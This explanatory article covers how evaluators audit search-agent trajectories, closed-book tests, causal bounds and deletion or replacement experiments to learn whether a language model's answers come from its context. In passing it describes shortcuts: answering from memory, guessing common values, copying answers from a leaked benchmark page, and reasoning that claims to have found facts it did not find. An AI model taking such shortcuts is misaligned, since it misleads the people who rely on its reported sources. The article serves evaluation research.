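# Auditing sampled reasoning trajectories to check whether a language model uses its context

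## What it means for a model to use its context

A language model can draw on two kinds of information when it answers a question. Its *parametric knowledge* is what it stored in its weights during training and can recall unaided. Its *context* is everything it receives at run time, including documents, search results, tool outputs, images and earlier turns of the conversation. People who give a model a contract, a medical record or a search engine usually want the answer to come from that material. The answer alone often does not show whether it came from there, so evaluators run experiments on the context and read samples of the model's recorded work.

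Suppose a model is given a lease and asked how much notice the tenant must give before moving out. The usual term is 30 days. A model that ignores the lease and gives the usual term will be right if the lease says 30 days and wrong if it says 45. So when the lease says 30 days, a correct answer doesn't show whether the model found the clause or would have said 30 days about any lease.

### What a trajectory contains

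An evaluator who wants to see more than those two words needs the *trajectory*, also called a rollout, which is the full record of one attempt at a task. It includes the model's written reasoning (the *reasoning trace*), its tool calls, what the tools returned and the final answer.

*Search agents*, models that issue search queries, read the results and then answer, produce trajectories with a regular structure. *Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained an agent whose trajectory is divided into blocks of thinking, search queries, retrieved information and answers, with a different pair of markers around each kind. When the model finishes a query, the software pauses it, searches a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, adds the results to the trajectory and lets the model continue. The loop ends when the model writes an answer or reaches a limit on the number of actions. The instructions allow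 any number of searches, including none.

In one of their short published runs, the question is whose death, dramatized in a stage play, helped end the death penalty in Australia. The model writes in its first block of thinking that it needs to find this out and will search. Its query repeats the question almost word for word. The search engine returns the opening of the Wikipedia article on Ronald Ryan, the last person legally executed in Australia, whose hanging drew large protests and led to the end of capital punishment there. The model writes in a second block of thinking that it has found the answer, then correctly names Ryan.

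In this record, the model wrote the thinking, the query and the answer, and the search engine supplied the passage. Jin and colleagues leave the retrieved text out of the training calculation, so training adjusts only the words the model produced. The part of the passage that the paper prints mentions protests but no stage play. The model's second block of thinking nevertheless presents the play as something it found, although that detail was already in the question. The answer still very probably came from the passage, since Ryan's name first appears in the record in the text the search engine returned.

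### Rewards that score the answer

Search-R1 learned by reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts, a rule scores them, and training makes the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. A *scalar reward* is a single number that scores a trajectory. An *outcome reward* is a scalar reward that depends only on whether the final answer is correct. Jin and colleagues give credit only when the answer exactly matches a reference string. This rule can reject an answer that the retrieved text supports. For example, when asked for the title of the rock band Weezer's debut album, their agent retrieved a passage describing a self-titled record often called "The Blue Album" and answered "Weezer". The reference answer was "The Blue Album", so the run counted as a failure.

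*Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR) means training a model on outcomes that a program can check. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training open language models. Earlier practice was to score responses with a second model trained to predict human preferences, and RLVR replaces that model with a checking function. In *Tulu 3*, the function returned 10 for a verifiably correct response and 0 otherwise, across roughly 30,000 mathematics problems and instructions with checkable constraints, and a penalty term kept the model from drifting too far from its starting point. If the reward is 1 or 0, its average equals the probability that the checker accepts a response (*Verifier Errors in RLVR*, 2026), so training increases that probability. The method needs tasks with objectively checkable outputs, and even there such rewards "usually capture only a narrow notion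 of quality", according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey.

A common algorithm for this kind of training is *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which scores each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same question. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, sampled 16 outputs per question. They rewarded correct final answers and a required output format, but did not constrain the content of the reasoning. Each output's *advantage* is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts at the lease question give the right notice period and earn a reward of 1, and the other four earn 0. The mean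 is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct attempt has an advantage of about +0.58 and each wrong one about −1.73. If all 16 attempts are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the rewards provide no training signal for that question, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out.

### Context use as cause and effect

A model *uses its context* when its answer depends causally on the content of that context, so that a relevant change to the content would change the answer or the reasoning. We can test this on the lease by replacing "30 days" with "45 days", leaving every other word alone, and asking again. The answer will change to 45 days if the model used the lease and stay at 30 if it supplied the usual term.

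Under that definition, the change has to be *relevant*, so a new name for the landlord should not affect the notice period the model gives. A change in the model's *reasoning* also counts, even if its answer stays the same. Suppose the edited clause says 3 days, and the model notices that this contradicts a schedule at the back of the lease and answers 30 days from the schedule. The answer is unchanged, but the edit affected how the model reached it. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss et al., 2024) allows for such cases in its conditions for an honest citation. If the relevant information in a cited document changes, the model should either produce a different statement or reach the same one differently, perhaps from other evidence or from memory.

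Because models sample their words, dependence comes in degrees. A model might answer "30 days" 98 times in 100 with the original lease. If the edited lease reduced that to 5 times in 100, the answer would depend more on the lease than if it fell only to 60. *The Laws of Context Allocation* (2026) measures dependence by how much the probability of the model's exact text drops when a document is removed from the context, and argues that only an intervention can isolate genuine use. This strong claim follows closely from the definition, because causal dependence concerns what the model would have done with a different context, and a single run contains only one context.

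People often mistake other properties of an answer for context use. An answer is *correct* if it matches the facts, and *supported* if a person who reads the context would find it there. Neither property establishes how the model arrived at the answer, as some variants of the lease case show.

| What the lease says | How the model answered | Answer | Correct | Supported by the lease | Depends on the lease |
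|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | Read the clause | 30 days | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 30 days | Gave the usual term | 30 days | Yes | Yes | No |
| 45 days | Gave the usual term | 30 days | No | No | No |
| 45 days; an amendment the model never received says 60 | Read the clause | 45 days | No | Yes | Yes |
| 45 days for the tenant, 90 for the landlord | Read the landlord's clause by mistake | 90 days | No | No | Yes |
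| Nothing; local law sets 30 days | Recalled the law, lease unopened | 30 days | Yes | No | No |

A citation to a supporting passage does not show that the model used the passage. For Wallat and colleagues, a citation is faithful only if the cited document was among those the model retrieved, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it. In their example, a model asked for the capital of Germany answers "Berlin" and cites a page that says so. The output would be identical if the model had recalled the answer and then attached a page that agreed, a process they call *post-rationalization*.

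A model can also use its context and still give a wrong answer. Another Search-R1 run concerns the winner of a season of the television contest *The Rap Game*. The agent searched for the winner of season 2, received an article about the winner of *Flavor of Love 2*, a different programme, and answered with that person's name. *Lazy Grounding* (2026) documents a similar failure, in which search agents find accurate evidence about a related question and give its answer to the question they were asked.

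Recall is also enough for some questions, such as what the capital of Germany is. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) trains search agents with a reward that gives extra credit for answering correctly without searching when the model could have answered unaided. But questions about the lease require the context, because general knowledge can't establish what a particular landlord and tenant signed.

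### Ways to be right without reading

A *shortcut* is a way of getting the reward without doing the work the task was meant to require. When the work is reading, the most obvious shortcut is recall from training data. How often recall succeeds depends on the questions and the model. Without retrieval, the 7-billion-parameter model that Jin and colleagues started from correctly answered 40.8% of questions on TriviaQA, a trivia benchmark, and 3.1% on MuSiQue, whose questions chain several facts together. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested two models without retrieval on the same 3,869 questions. DeepSeek got 36.65% exactly right and Qwen3-32B got 18.58%. The researchers chose Qwen3-32B for their experiments so that its answers would reflect the evidence it received. That was a sensible choice, although the model could still answer nearly one in five questions without any evidence.

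A model may be able to answer even a hard question from memory. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) tested agents on BrowseComp, a benchmark of difficult web-research questions, with all tools removed. The best agent reached 44.5% when allowed four tries per question. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) examined 366 questions where some agents retrieved the key evidence and others missed it. Agents that found the evidence were right 73.8% of the time, against 2.2% for those that missed it, so recall cannot explain most of the success on those questions. The two papers' results can both hold, because agents that search without finding the evidence are in a different position from agents that must answer at once from memory.

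Memory can also affect an answer without supplying it. *MemoReason* (2026) replaced the familiar entities in documents with fictitious ones, and models performed worse. But their wrong answers were seldom the ones that had been correct for the original documents. Familiarity seems to have helped the models reason over the text rather than skip it.

A model can also guess the most common value without remembering any particular document. If the correct answer is 30 days for 80 of the 100 leases in a test set, a model that always outputs 30 days scores 80%, even if it never uses the text of the leases.

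Sometimes the wording of a question gives away all or most of the answer. "Is the tenant really bound to give as much as 45 days' notice?" contains the number. Several of the Search-R1 examples name both candidates, such as the question of whether Jed Hoyer or John William Henry II is older, so a random guess between them would be right half the time.

Finally, a model with web access may find a page that lists a benchmark's questions and answers. Under the definition above, copying an answer from that page counts as using the context, because the page is a tool output and the answer depends on it, even though the model bypassed the document it was supposed to read. Anyone checking for context use therefore has to identify which part of the context the answer depends on.

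### What an audit is

An *audit* here means drawing a sample of trajectories and labelling each one by how the model reached its answer. Someone with 10,000 runs of a lease-reading agent might draw 200 at random. The labels could separate runs that found the clause and answered from it, opened the lease but never reached the clause, answered without opening the lease, or took the number from somewhere else. Another label is useful for runs where the record doesn't show which of these happened. The labeller can hand some or all of the work to another language model, called an *LLM judge*.

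Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, identify three things a reader can check in a search agent's trajectory: whether each query follows from the reasoning before it, whether the reasoning after a retrieved passage draws on that passage, and whether the answer follows from the last block of reasoning. The second check matters most for context use. If a fact appears in the model's reasoning only after it appears in a retrieved passage, that is good evidence that the model used the passage, while a fact that was in no retrieved passage suggests recall.

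The run about Hoyer and Henry shows how hard the labelling can be. The agent retrieved a passage that gives Henry's date of birth, 13 September 1949. It then searched for Hoyer's birth year and received a passage about his career that it had already seen. The part of that passage that Jin and colleagues print contains no date of birth. The model then wrote that it had "found out" that Hoyer was born on 7 December 1973, and it correctly named Henry as the older man. The date may be in the part of the passage that the paper cuts off, or the model may have recalled it. Even without a birth date, a careful reader could conclude that Hoyer is younger, because the printed part says that he played in a collegiate baseball league in the summer of 1995. An auditor with the complete passage could check whether it contains the date, but would have to change the passage and run the model again to learn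 whether the model would have followed a different date.

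## Why a reward for correct answers cannot show where the answer came from

Someone who reads the run about Hoyer and Henry can see the retrieved passages and the model's reasoning. The outcome reward for the same run is only a single number, 1, because Henry is the right answer. The reward would be the same whether the model took Hoyer's birth date from a passage, recalled it, or picked Henry at random.

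### Many trajectories, one number

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, so different trajectories can get the same score. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (Zhao, Hao and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of four trajectories that all answer "1945" and earn a reward of 1. One cites two independent sources, and another cites three pages that all trace back to the same source. In the other two, the agent retrieved evidence that conflicted with its answer and either ignored it or wrongly cited it as support.

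Zhao and colleagues examined 256 runs of Tencent's deployed Yuanbao search assistant, all of which had passed a check of the final answer. In 33.2% of them, the assistant cited several pages that came from a single source. This finding concerns how well the documents support an answer and doesn't establish what caused it, but an outcome reward measures neither.

Collecting more rewards doesn't help. Suppose a model reads the lease in a share *p* of its attempts. It is right in a share *α* of the attempts where it reads and a share *β* of those where it relies on memory. Then

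average reward = *pα* + (1 − *p*)*β*

An average reward of 0.80 fits a model that is right 80% of the time, whether it always reads the context or never does. It also fits a model that reads the context in half its attempts, with 100% accuracy when it reads and 60% when it doesn't. A million more attempts would give a more precise average but would not help distinguish these explanations. Statisticians say that *p*, the share of attempts in which the model reads the context, is *not identifiable* from such data. Analysing each question separately doesn't help, because repeated rewards on one question show only how often the model gets that question right.

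Comparing correct answers with one another won't work either. *Gradients Know What Outcomes Don't* (2026) points out that an outcome reward has exactly zero variance among correct responses. Within that group, the reward therefore can't correlate with anything, including whether the model opened the lease.

Running the model again can recover some of the information that the reward leaves out. In *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation*, Qian, Mosallanezhad and colleagues (2026) took attempts at mathematics problems, cut off the last 10% of the reasoning and had the model write new endings. For short, correct attempts at hard problems, as few as 74% of the new endings were correct on average, so some lucky guesses had received full reward even though the checker was nearly perfect. Averaging over several endings helps to distinguish lucky guesses from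 settled reasoning. It would not distinguish recall from reading, because a model that had already written "the usual term is 30 days" from memory would end with 30 days almost every time.

### What two accuracy scores reveal

A more useful extra measurement is a *closed-book test*, in which the model answers the same questions without the context. Let *a* be the model's accuracy with the context and *c* its accuracy without it. We want to know what share of the answers that were correct with the context would have been wrong without it.

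Suppose a model correctly answers 80 of 100 questions about leases when it is given the leases and 35 when it isn't, so *a* = 0.80 and *c* = 0.35. If all 35 are among the 80, then 45 of the 80 correct answers (56%) needed the lease. If the 35 instead include all 20 questions that the model gets wrong with the lease, then only 15 of the 80 correct answers were available without it and 65 (81%) needed it. The two scores aren't enough to determine where in this range the true share lies.

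The general formula follows from the *Fréchet inequalities*, which limit how much two events can overlap when we know only the probability of each:

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

The overlap can't be larger than the smaller event. If the two probabilities add up to more than 1, the events must overlap by at least the excess. Let A be "right with the context" and B be "wrong without it", so that P(A) = *a* and P(B) = 1 − *c*. Substituting these gives

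max(0, *a* − *c*) ≤ P(right with and wrong without) ≤ min(*a*, 1 − *c*)

We want this as a share of the correct answers, so we divide by *a*:

max(0, (*a* − *c*)/*a*) ≤ share that needed the context ≤ min(1, (1 − *c*)/*a*)

In causal inference, the share of correct answers that needed the context is called the *probability of necessity*. In *Probabilities of Causation* (2013, first published in 2000), Tian and Pearl define it as the probability that an outcome would not have occurred without a particular cause, given that both occurred. They derive the same bounds and prove them sharp, meaning that they can't be narrowed without more data or stronger assumptions. They also mention that courts have often required a doubling of risk before holding someone responsible for a harm. The same threshold applies here, because if accuracy with the context is more than twice the closed-book accuracy,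 more than half of the correct answers needed the context.

These bounds assume that the evaluator decides which runs receive the context, but in the ordinary logs of a search agent, the agent decides. Suppose an agent searches on 60 of 100 questions and gets 45 of them right, and answers the other 40 from memory and gets 36 right. Its accuracy is 75% when it searches and 90% when it doesn't. The agent may search mainly when it doesn't know the answer, so this difference doesn't show that searching hurts accuracy.

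Adding an experiment to those logs can establish a minimum for how many correct answers needed the search. Suppose the evaluator turns off search for all 100 questions and the agent gets 39 right. If its answers to the 40 unsearched questions stay the same, 36 of the 39 come from those questions and only three from the questions it had searched. At least 42 of its 45 correct searched answers, or 93%, therefore needed the search. Tian and Pearl give the general formula for combining logged and experimental data.

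Assuming that the context never turned a right answer into a wrong one also narrows the range. In the lease example, the share would then be exactly (*a* − *c*)/*a*, or 56%. But a misleading passage can spoil an answer the model would have got right without it, so an evaluator shouldn't take this assumption for granted.

It is safer to split the questions into groups, since extra information about each case can tighten the bounds, as Kuroki (2012), in *Stratified Analysis of "Probabilities of Causation"*, showed. Suppose 50 of the leases have common notice periods and 50 have unusual ones:

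| Leases | Right with lease | Right without lease | Correct answers that needed the lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 with common terms | 48 | 35 | 13 to 15 |
| 50 with unusual terms | 32 | 0 | 32 |
| All 100, adding the two groups | 80 | 35 | 45 to 47 |

The overall scores are the same as before, but the range has shrunk from 56–81% to 56–59%.

### Testing the same questions both ways

The finest possible split puts each question in a group of its own. This works best with *deterministic decoding*, in which the model always produces the same output for the same input. The evaluator runs every question once with the context and once without, and keeps the pairs together. The result for the 100 leases might be:

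| | Right without the lease | Wrong without the lease |
|---|---|---|
| **Right with the lease** | 30 | 50 |
| **Wrong with the lease** | 5 | 15 |

The model still answers 80 questions correctly with the lease and 35 without it, but now we know that exactly 50 of the 80 correct answers, or 62.5%, would have been wrong without the lease. We couldn't determine this number earlier because we had kept only the two averages, not each question's results with and without the lease.

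Some uncertainty returns if the model samples its words. Suppose it answers one question correctly in 90% of runs with the lease and 50% without it. For this question, the bounds imply that between 44% and 56% of the correct runs with the lease would have been wrong without it. More runs would estimate both rates more precisely, but wouldn't show what a particular correct run would have produced without the lease.

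It is hard to define what a random process "would have" done under different conditions. Tian and Pearl assume that fixed but unknown conditions, such as a patient's susceptibility to a drug, determine each outcome. They say this assumption fails in quantum mechanics, where the randomness is intrinsic. A sampled answer also depends on fresh random draws. An evaluator could reuse the same random numbers in both runs, but removing the lease changes the probabilities that those numbers are used to sample from, so this is only one of many possible ways to pair the runs. It is usually more sensible to report each question's success rates with and without the lease than to classify individual runs.

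### Knowing the answer and reading it too

Even a perfect closed-book test cannot show where an answer came from if the model would have been right without the context. For example, a model may know that 30 days is the usual term and also read "30 days" in the lease. Its answer stays the same when the lease is removed, even though it may have taken the answer from the lease when it was there.

Philosophers call this *overdetermination*. The term usually refers to causes that are not necessary for the effects they contribute to, according to *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017). In an example from *Causes and Explanations* (2013), two arsonists drop lit matches in different parts of a dry forest, and either match alone would burn it down. Stopping one arsonist would not have saved the forest, but it would be strange to conclude that neither caused the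 fire.

The closed-book test is a version of the legal *but-for test*, which checks whether the injury would have happened without the defendant's act. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) describes another problem with this test, called *preemption*, in which one potential cause acts before another can. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. The situation is much the same when a model reads the answer in the clause but could have recalled it from memory.

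Doubts about preemption led the philosopher David Lewis to revise his theory of causation, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*. Lewis first considered whether the effect would have occurred without the cause, and later whether altering the cause would have altered the effect. For the lease, this means changing the clause to 45 days instead of removing it. If a model answers 30 days without the lease and 45 days with the edited one, it can give the usual term unaided but uses the document when it has it.

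Deleting a fact tests whether the model can reach the answer without it. Replacing the fact tests which source prevails when the document and the model's memory disagree. An evaluator who does both can get four combinations of results:

| Answer with the lease removed | Answer with the clause changed to 45 days | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 45 days | The model needs the lease and follows it |
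| 30 days | 45 days | The model knows the usual term but follows the lease |
| 30 days | 30 days | The model didn't read the clause, or read it and overruled it |
| Wrong | 30 days | Another part of the lease gives the answer, or seeing a lease prompts the model to give the usual term |

The third row shows why a conflicting fact can also mislead. If an edited encyclopedia article names the wrong capital of Germany, a model may read it carefully, decide it contains an error, and still answer "Berlin". *MemoReason* therefore separates documents in which everything has changed from those in which only some familiar facts have changed, which can conflict with the model's memory.

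The context was necessary for 56–81% of the correct answers. Many of the others may be overdetermined, meaning that the model used the context but could have answered correctly without it. The model could therefore have used the context for up to 100% of the correct answers.

The 56% isn't a completely safe lower limit either. Without the lease, a model might say it can't see one, which counts as a wrong answer even if it would have guessed 30 days when pressed. The closed-book score would then be too low, and the context would appear more necessary than it was. Telling the model to give its best guess without the document should reduce this problem. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with their measure of reliance on evidence. Deleting text creates an unfamiliar input, which may cause some of the change in the model's answers.

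### Equal credit during training

Rewards also determine what a model learns, and GRPO, the training algorithm that compares attempts at the same question, has no way to favour one route to a correct answer over another. Suppose a model makes four attempts at a lease whose notice period for the tenant is 30 days:

| What the model did | Answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the tenant's clause | 30 days | 1 | +0.5 |
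| Gave the usual term without opening the lease | 30 days | 1 | +0.5 |
| Opened the lease, missed the clause and gave the usual term | 30 days | 1 | +0.5 |
| Read the landlord's clause by mistake | 90 days | 0 | −1.5 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the *sample* standard deviation is 0.5. Cheng and colleagues also use the sample version, which divides the sum of squared differences by one less than the number of attempts. The earlier example with 16 attempts used the *population* version, which here would give +0.58 for each correct attempt and −1.73 for the incorrect one. *OR Else* (2026) notes that GRPO's estimates depend on this choice. The three correct attempts receive equal credit under either version.

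*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an attempt the same advantage. Training therefore reinforces "the usual term is 30 days" in one attempt as strongly as it reinforces a quotation from the clause in another. In this group, the advantages add up to +1 for the two attempts that relied on memory and −1 for the two that read a clause. The net effect is to train the model away from reading, because one of the two readings was careless.

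The size of the advantage doesn't show how the model reached its answer either. It depends only on how many attempts in the group were correct, as *The Thinking Leakage in Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) shows for groups of five. A correct attempt gets +1.79 if it is the only one and +0.45 if four of the five are correct. A lucky guess on a difficult question can therefore get four times as much credit as a careful reading on an easy one.

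There is a good counterargument, which is that these accidents might average out. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, prove that in large groups GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, provided that sound reasoning leads to correct answers more often than unsound reasoning does. Nothing in the proof is specific to sound reasoning, and they reuse it themselves to compare long reasoning with short. We can apply it to reading and recall. With *p*, *α* and *β* as before and *σ* for the standard deviation of the rewards, the average advantages are

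reading: (1 − *p*)(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

recall: −*p*(*α* − *β*)/*σ*

Suppose the model reads in half its attempts and is right 95% of the time when it reads and 35% when it recalls. The average advantages are then about +0.63 for reading and −0.63 for recall, so training encourages reading. Now suppose recall is right 80% of the time, because the usual term is correct for 80% of the leases, and reading is right only 75% of the time, because the model often makes mistakes in long documents. The averages are then about −0.06 for reading and +0.06 for recall, so training slowly discourages reading. If the two routes are equally accurate, training favours neither.

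Wen and colleagues accept that their assumption can fail and that training may then reinforce bad reasoning that happens to give right answers. The evidence from mathematics problems is mixed. In their own training run, the share of correct answers reached by sound reasoning rose steadily, but a substantial fraction still had flawed reasoning when the model was answering most of the easier questions correctly. *FAPO* (2025) reports flawed reasoning in 20–40% of correct attempts across several models, and found that the share stayed near 30% as accuracy improved. Both studies relied on a language model to judge the reasoning, and neither tested whether models read documents. Still, their results suggest that rising accuracy is weak evidence about how a model gets its answers.

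### When memory is no help

Outcome rewards are easiest to defend on questions that a model can't answer without the context. If the closed-book score is close to zero, a correct answer is good evidence that the model used the context. With *a* = 0.80 and *c* = 0.02, at least 97.5% of the correct answers needed it. Evaluators can aim for a low closed-book score by using fictitious documents or ones written after the model's training ended. An outcome reward is then a reasonable measure of context use, and it takes much less work than reading trajectories.

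The closed-book score, *c*, has to be low *relative to* the score with the context, *a*, because the lower bound on the share of correct answers that needed the context is 1 − *c*/*a*. To show that at least 95% of correct answers needed it, *c* must be no more than a twentieth of *a*. On MuSiQue, a benchmark of multi-step questions, one of the untrained models that Cheng and colleagues tested scored only 4.1% without retrieval. But it scored only 7.4% with retrieval, so the lower bound is just 45%.

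New or fictitious documents don't guarantee a low closed-book score. A made-up lease may still have a 30-day notice period, so guessing the usual term can work. *MemoReason* keeps its fictitious numbers within limited ranges around the real ones so that the documents stay plausible, and some of its questions deliberately have the same answer in the real and fictitious versions. Evaluators therefore need to measure the closed-book score instead of assuming it is zero, and to measure it again after further training, since the model may have learned the answers.

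A low closed-book score also doesn't show which part of the context the model used. If a lease mentions only one number of days, a model can answer correctly by copying that number without working out what it refers to. Its answer depends on the lease, but copying would fail on a lease that gives separate notice periods for the tenant and the landlord.

Success on unfamiliar documents may not carry over to familiar ones. A model has to read a fictitious lease to find the answer. Given a standard lease with a 30-day notice period, the same model could answer without reading the clause and still earn full reward.

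## Experiments that remove or change the context

To find out whether a model used the notice clause in a standard lease, an evaluator has to change the lease and run the model again. The simplest change is to remove the lease. The evaluator can also fill it with invented facts, delete or alter only the fact that contains the answer, or copy words into a passage where they don't belong. Evaluators can then check readers' labels of the trajectories against the results. Some published numbers are weaker evidence than they first seem, often because of which runs the researchers counted.

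### Taking the context away

*Think Big, Search Small* reports closed-book scores and scores with search on the same 3,869 questions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 37.24% as an agent that ran its own searches, while DeepSeek scored 36.65% from memory. Qwen3-32B scored 31.38% with search and 18.58% without. By the bounds in the previous section, at least 41% of Qwen3-32B's correct answers with search needed it. For DeepSeek, the minimum is under 2%, assuming both scores come from the same version of the model. The maximum for either model is 100%.

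Search added little to DeepSeek's score, but DeepSeek may still have used what it found. It may have been able to get many of the answers from either the search results or its own knowledge, or the search may have corrected some answers and made about as many others wrong.

The researchers had already removed 256 of the original 4,125 questions because an agent answered them without searching. DeepSeek could still answer more than a third of the remaining questions from memory, so an agent's decision to search is weak evidence that it needed to.

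Closed-book scores also depend on how strictly the evaluator marks answers. Cheng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, on Natural Questions (NQ), a benchmark of real user questions that Wikipedia can answer. Without retrieval, the model's answer exactly matched the reference answer on 14.2% of questions and contained it on 21.1%. An evaluator using the stricter rule would conclude that more answers needed the context.

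### Giving the model invented documents

A model can't recall facts about people and places that don't exist. *MemoReason* takes the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics, such as the Apollo program, and asks 12 questions about each. It then replaces the names, dates and numbers in every article in ten different ways, which produces 12,000 fictitious questions. The structure of the document and the steps needed to answer each question stay the same, so a difference in accuracy between the real and fictitious versions should come from how familiar the content is.

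Making the replacements consistent takes a lot of work. If a real article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the invented numbers must also add up. An AI agent drafted the annotations, questions and answers, and 15 people then spent about 200 hours checking them. They had to intervene in almost half of the question-answer pairs.

On reasoning questions whose answers change with the facts, all nine models scored 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points lower on the fictitious documents than on the real ones. The largest drop for any type of reasoning was 15.7 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the most accurate model, fell from 95.67% on the real documents to 92.30% on the fictitious ones, so its error rate rose by 78%. All nine models also did worse on questions that only required finding a fact stated in the text, although three of those drops were not statistically significant.

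The models' wrong answers seldom matched the correct answers for the real documents. On the reasoning questions, 1.0% to 3.2% of them matched, depending on the model. The paper concludes that the main problem is not direct recall, in which a model remembers an answer about the real document instead of working it out.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model could answer from memory about the real document and by reading the fictitious one, and its mistakes on the fictitious one would still rarely match the real facts. Once the names and dates have changed, little in the document would prompt a model to recall the Apollo program. The models' high scores on fictitious documents are better evidence that they can answer by reading, but they don't show that the models do so when the document is familiar.

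The researchers also replaced only some of the facts in each document. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced facts rose towards 50%, then partly recovered as it approached 100%. Unlike a fully invented article, a half-changed article about Apollo contradicts what the model knows about Apollo.

### Deleting or replacing the evidence

Cheng and colleagues' Search-G1 applies both deletion and replacement to search agents. In the deletion test, the researchers delete the text that the search returned after the agent has read and reasoned about it, but before it writes its answer. The model then answers using only the question, its queries and its reasoning. If the new answer differs from the original, they count the original as relying on the evidence.

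On NQ, deleting the passages changed 72.4% of the answers from a 3-billion-parameter model and 68.1% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model. In a separate set of 3,663 correct answers from the smaller model, it changed 2,015, or 55%. The model may have been able to produce the other 45% without the passages, or it may have copied those answers into its reasoning before the researchers deleted the passages.

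The replacement test starts with questions that an agent answered correctly after searching. The researchers replace the correct answer in the retrieved documents with a different name or value, then have the agent answer again. As with the edited lease, an agent that relies on memory should keep its old answer.

On NQ, Search-R1, which learned mainly from a reward for correct answers, kept its original answer in only 4.9% of these cases with the 3-billion-parameter model and 4.6% with the larger one. The untrained models kept theirs in 6.9% and 6.1%. Cheng and colleagues used a modified Search-R1 that also received a fixed bonus for answering correctly without searching, so these figures don't describe the original agent exactly. Still, they are evidence against the worry that outcome rewards produce agents that search, ignore what they find, and answer from memory.

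The first of three reasons to treat the 5% with caution is that the test can only replace an answer that appears in the retrieved documents. If an agent searched, found nothing useful and gave the right answer from memory, there was nothing to replace. Human annotators read 180 correct answers that Search-R1 gave after searching and found that the evidence failed to support 17.2% of them. Recall is most likely in those runs, and the replacement test may leave many of them out.

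An answer can also change without following the documents. The researchers sort the results into answers that adopt the new fact, answers that stay the same and answers that change to something else. An edit that confused the model would produce answers in the last group, which would lower the share of unchanged answers just as adopting the new fact would.

Finally, another result in the paper is hard to reconcile with such a low rate. The researchers score each run 1.0 if the answer follows the new fact, 0.6 if it changes to something else and 0.3 if it stays the same. On 1,024 questions from 2WikiMultiHopQA, a benchmark that requires combining facts from several articles, the runs in which Search-R1 searched and answered correctly averaged 0.534. Since only unchanged answers score below 0.6, at least 22% of the answers must have stayed the same to produce that average. Yet the paper reports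 that only 5.8% did so on the full benchmark, and it doesn't explain the difference.

### Predicting the result from inside the model

Running the deletion test on every attempt during training could require up to 16,000 extra answers, one per attempt, for every 25 training updates. Cheng and colleagues instead train small classifiers, called *readouts*, to make two predictions from the model's *hidden state*, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. One uses the state at the end of the prompt, before any search, to predict whether the model could answer without retrieval. The other uses the state at the end of the answer to predict whether deleting the evidence would change that answer.

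With the smaller model, the second readout reached an AUC of 0.959 on NQ and 0.871 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. With the larger model, it reached 0.971 and 0.914. AUC here is the probability that the readout gives a higher score to a randomly chosen run in which deletion changed the answer than to a randomly chosen run in which it didn't. Guessing would give 0.5.

Simpler clues did much worse. With the smaller model on NQ, the AUC was 0.548 for the number of searches, 0.557 for the length of the response, and 0.589 for the overlap between the words of the answer and the words of the evidence. The low score for overlap matters because people who read trajectories are likely to look for matching words first. Matching words showed that the answer was available in the evidence, but they were weak evidence of whether the answer would change without it.

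The readouts also had to be refitted as training changed the model. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the researchers fitted one set of readouts only at the start of training. By checkpoint 150, its AUC for predicting the deletion result had fallen to 0.589 for the smaller model and 0.608 for the larger one, and it predicted closed-book success no better than chance. Readouts refitted during training still scored 0.878 and 0.891 on the deletion result, and 0.786 and 0.804 on closed-book success. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a readout calibrated on one version of a model will work on the next.

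The training reward combines the two predictions. Let *b* be the predicted chance that the model can answer without retrieval, and let *d* be the predicted chance that deleting the evidence would change its answer. Then

correct answer after searching: reward = 1 + 0.6*d*(1 − *b*) − 0.02*c*

correct answer without searching: reward = 1 + 0.5*b*

Here *c* is 1 if the agent searched more than once and 0 otherwise. A wrong answer earns 0.05 and an output in the wrong format earns −0.1, so a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one.

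Suppose *b* is 0.1, meaning the model probably doesn't know the answer, and *d* is 0.9. A correct answer after one search earns 1.49, while a lucky answer without a search earns 1.05. If *b* is 0.9 instead, the searched answer earns 1.05 and the direct one earns 1.45. The model therefore earns more by searching when it needs to and answering directly when it doesn't. When every attempt at a question is correct and uses the same number of searches, *b* affects them all equally, so only *d* determines which get more credit.

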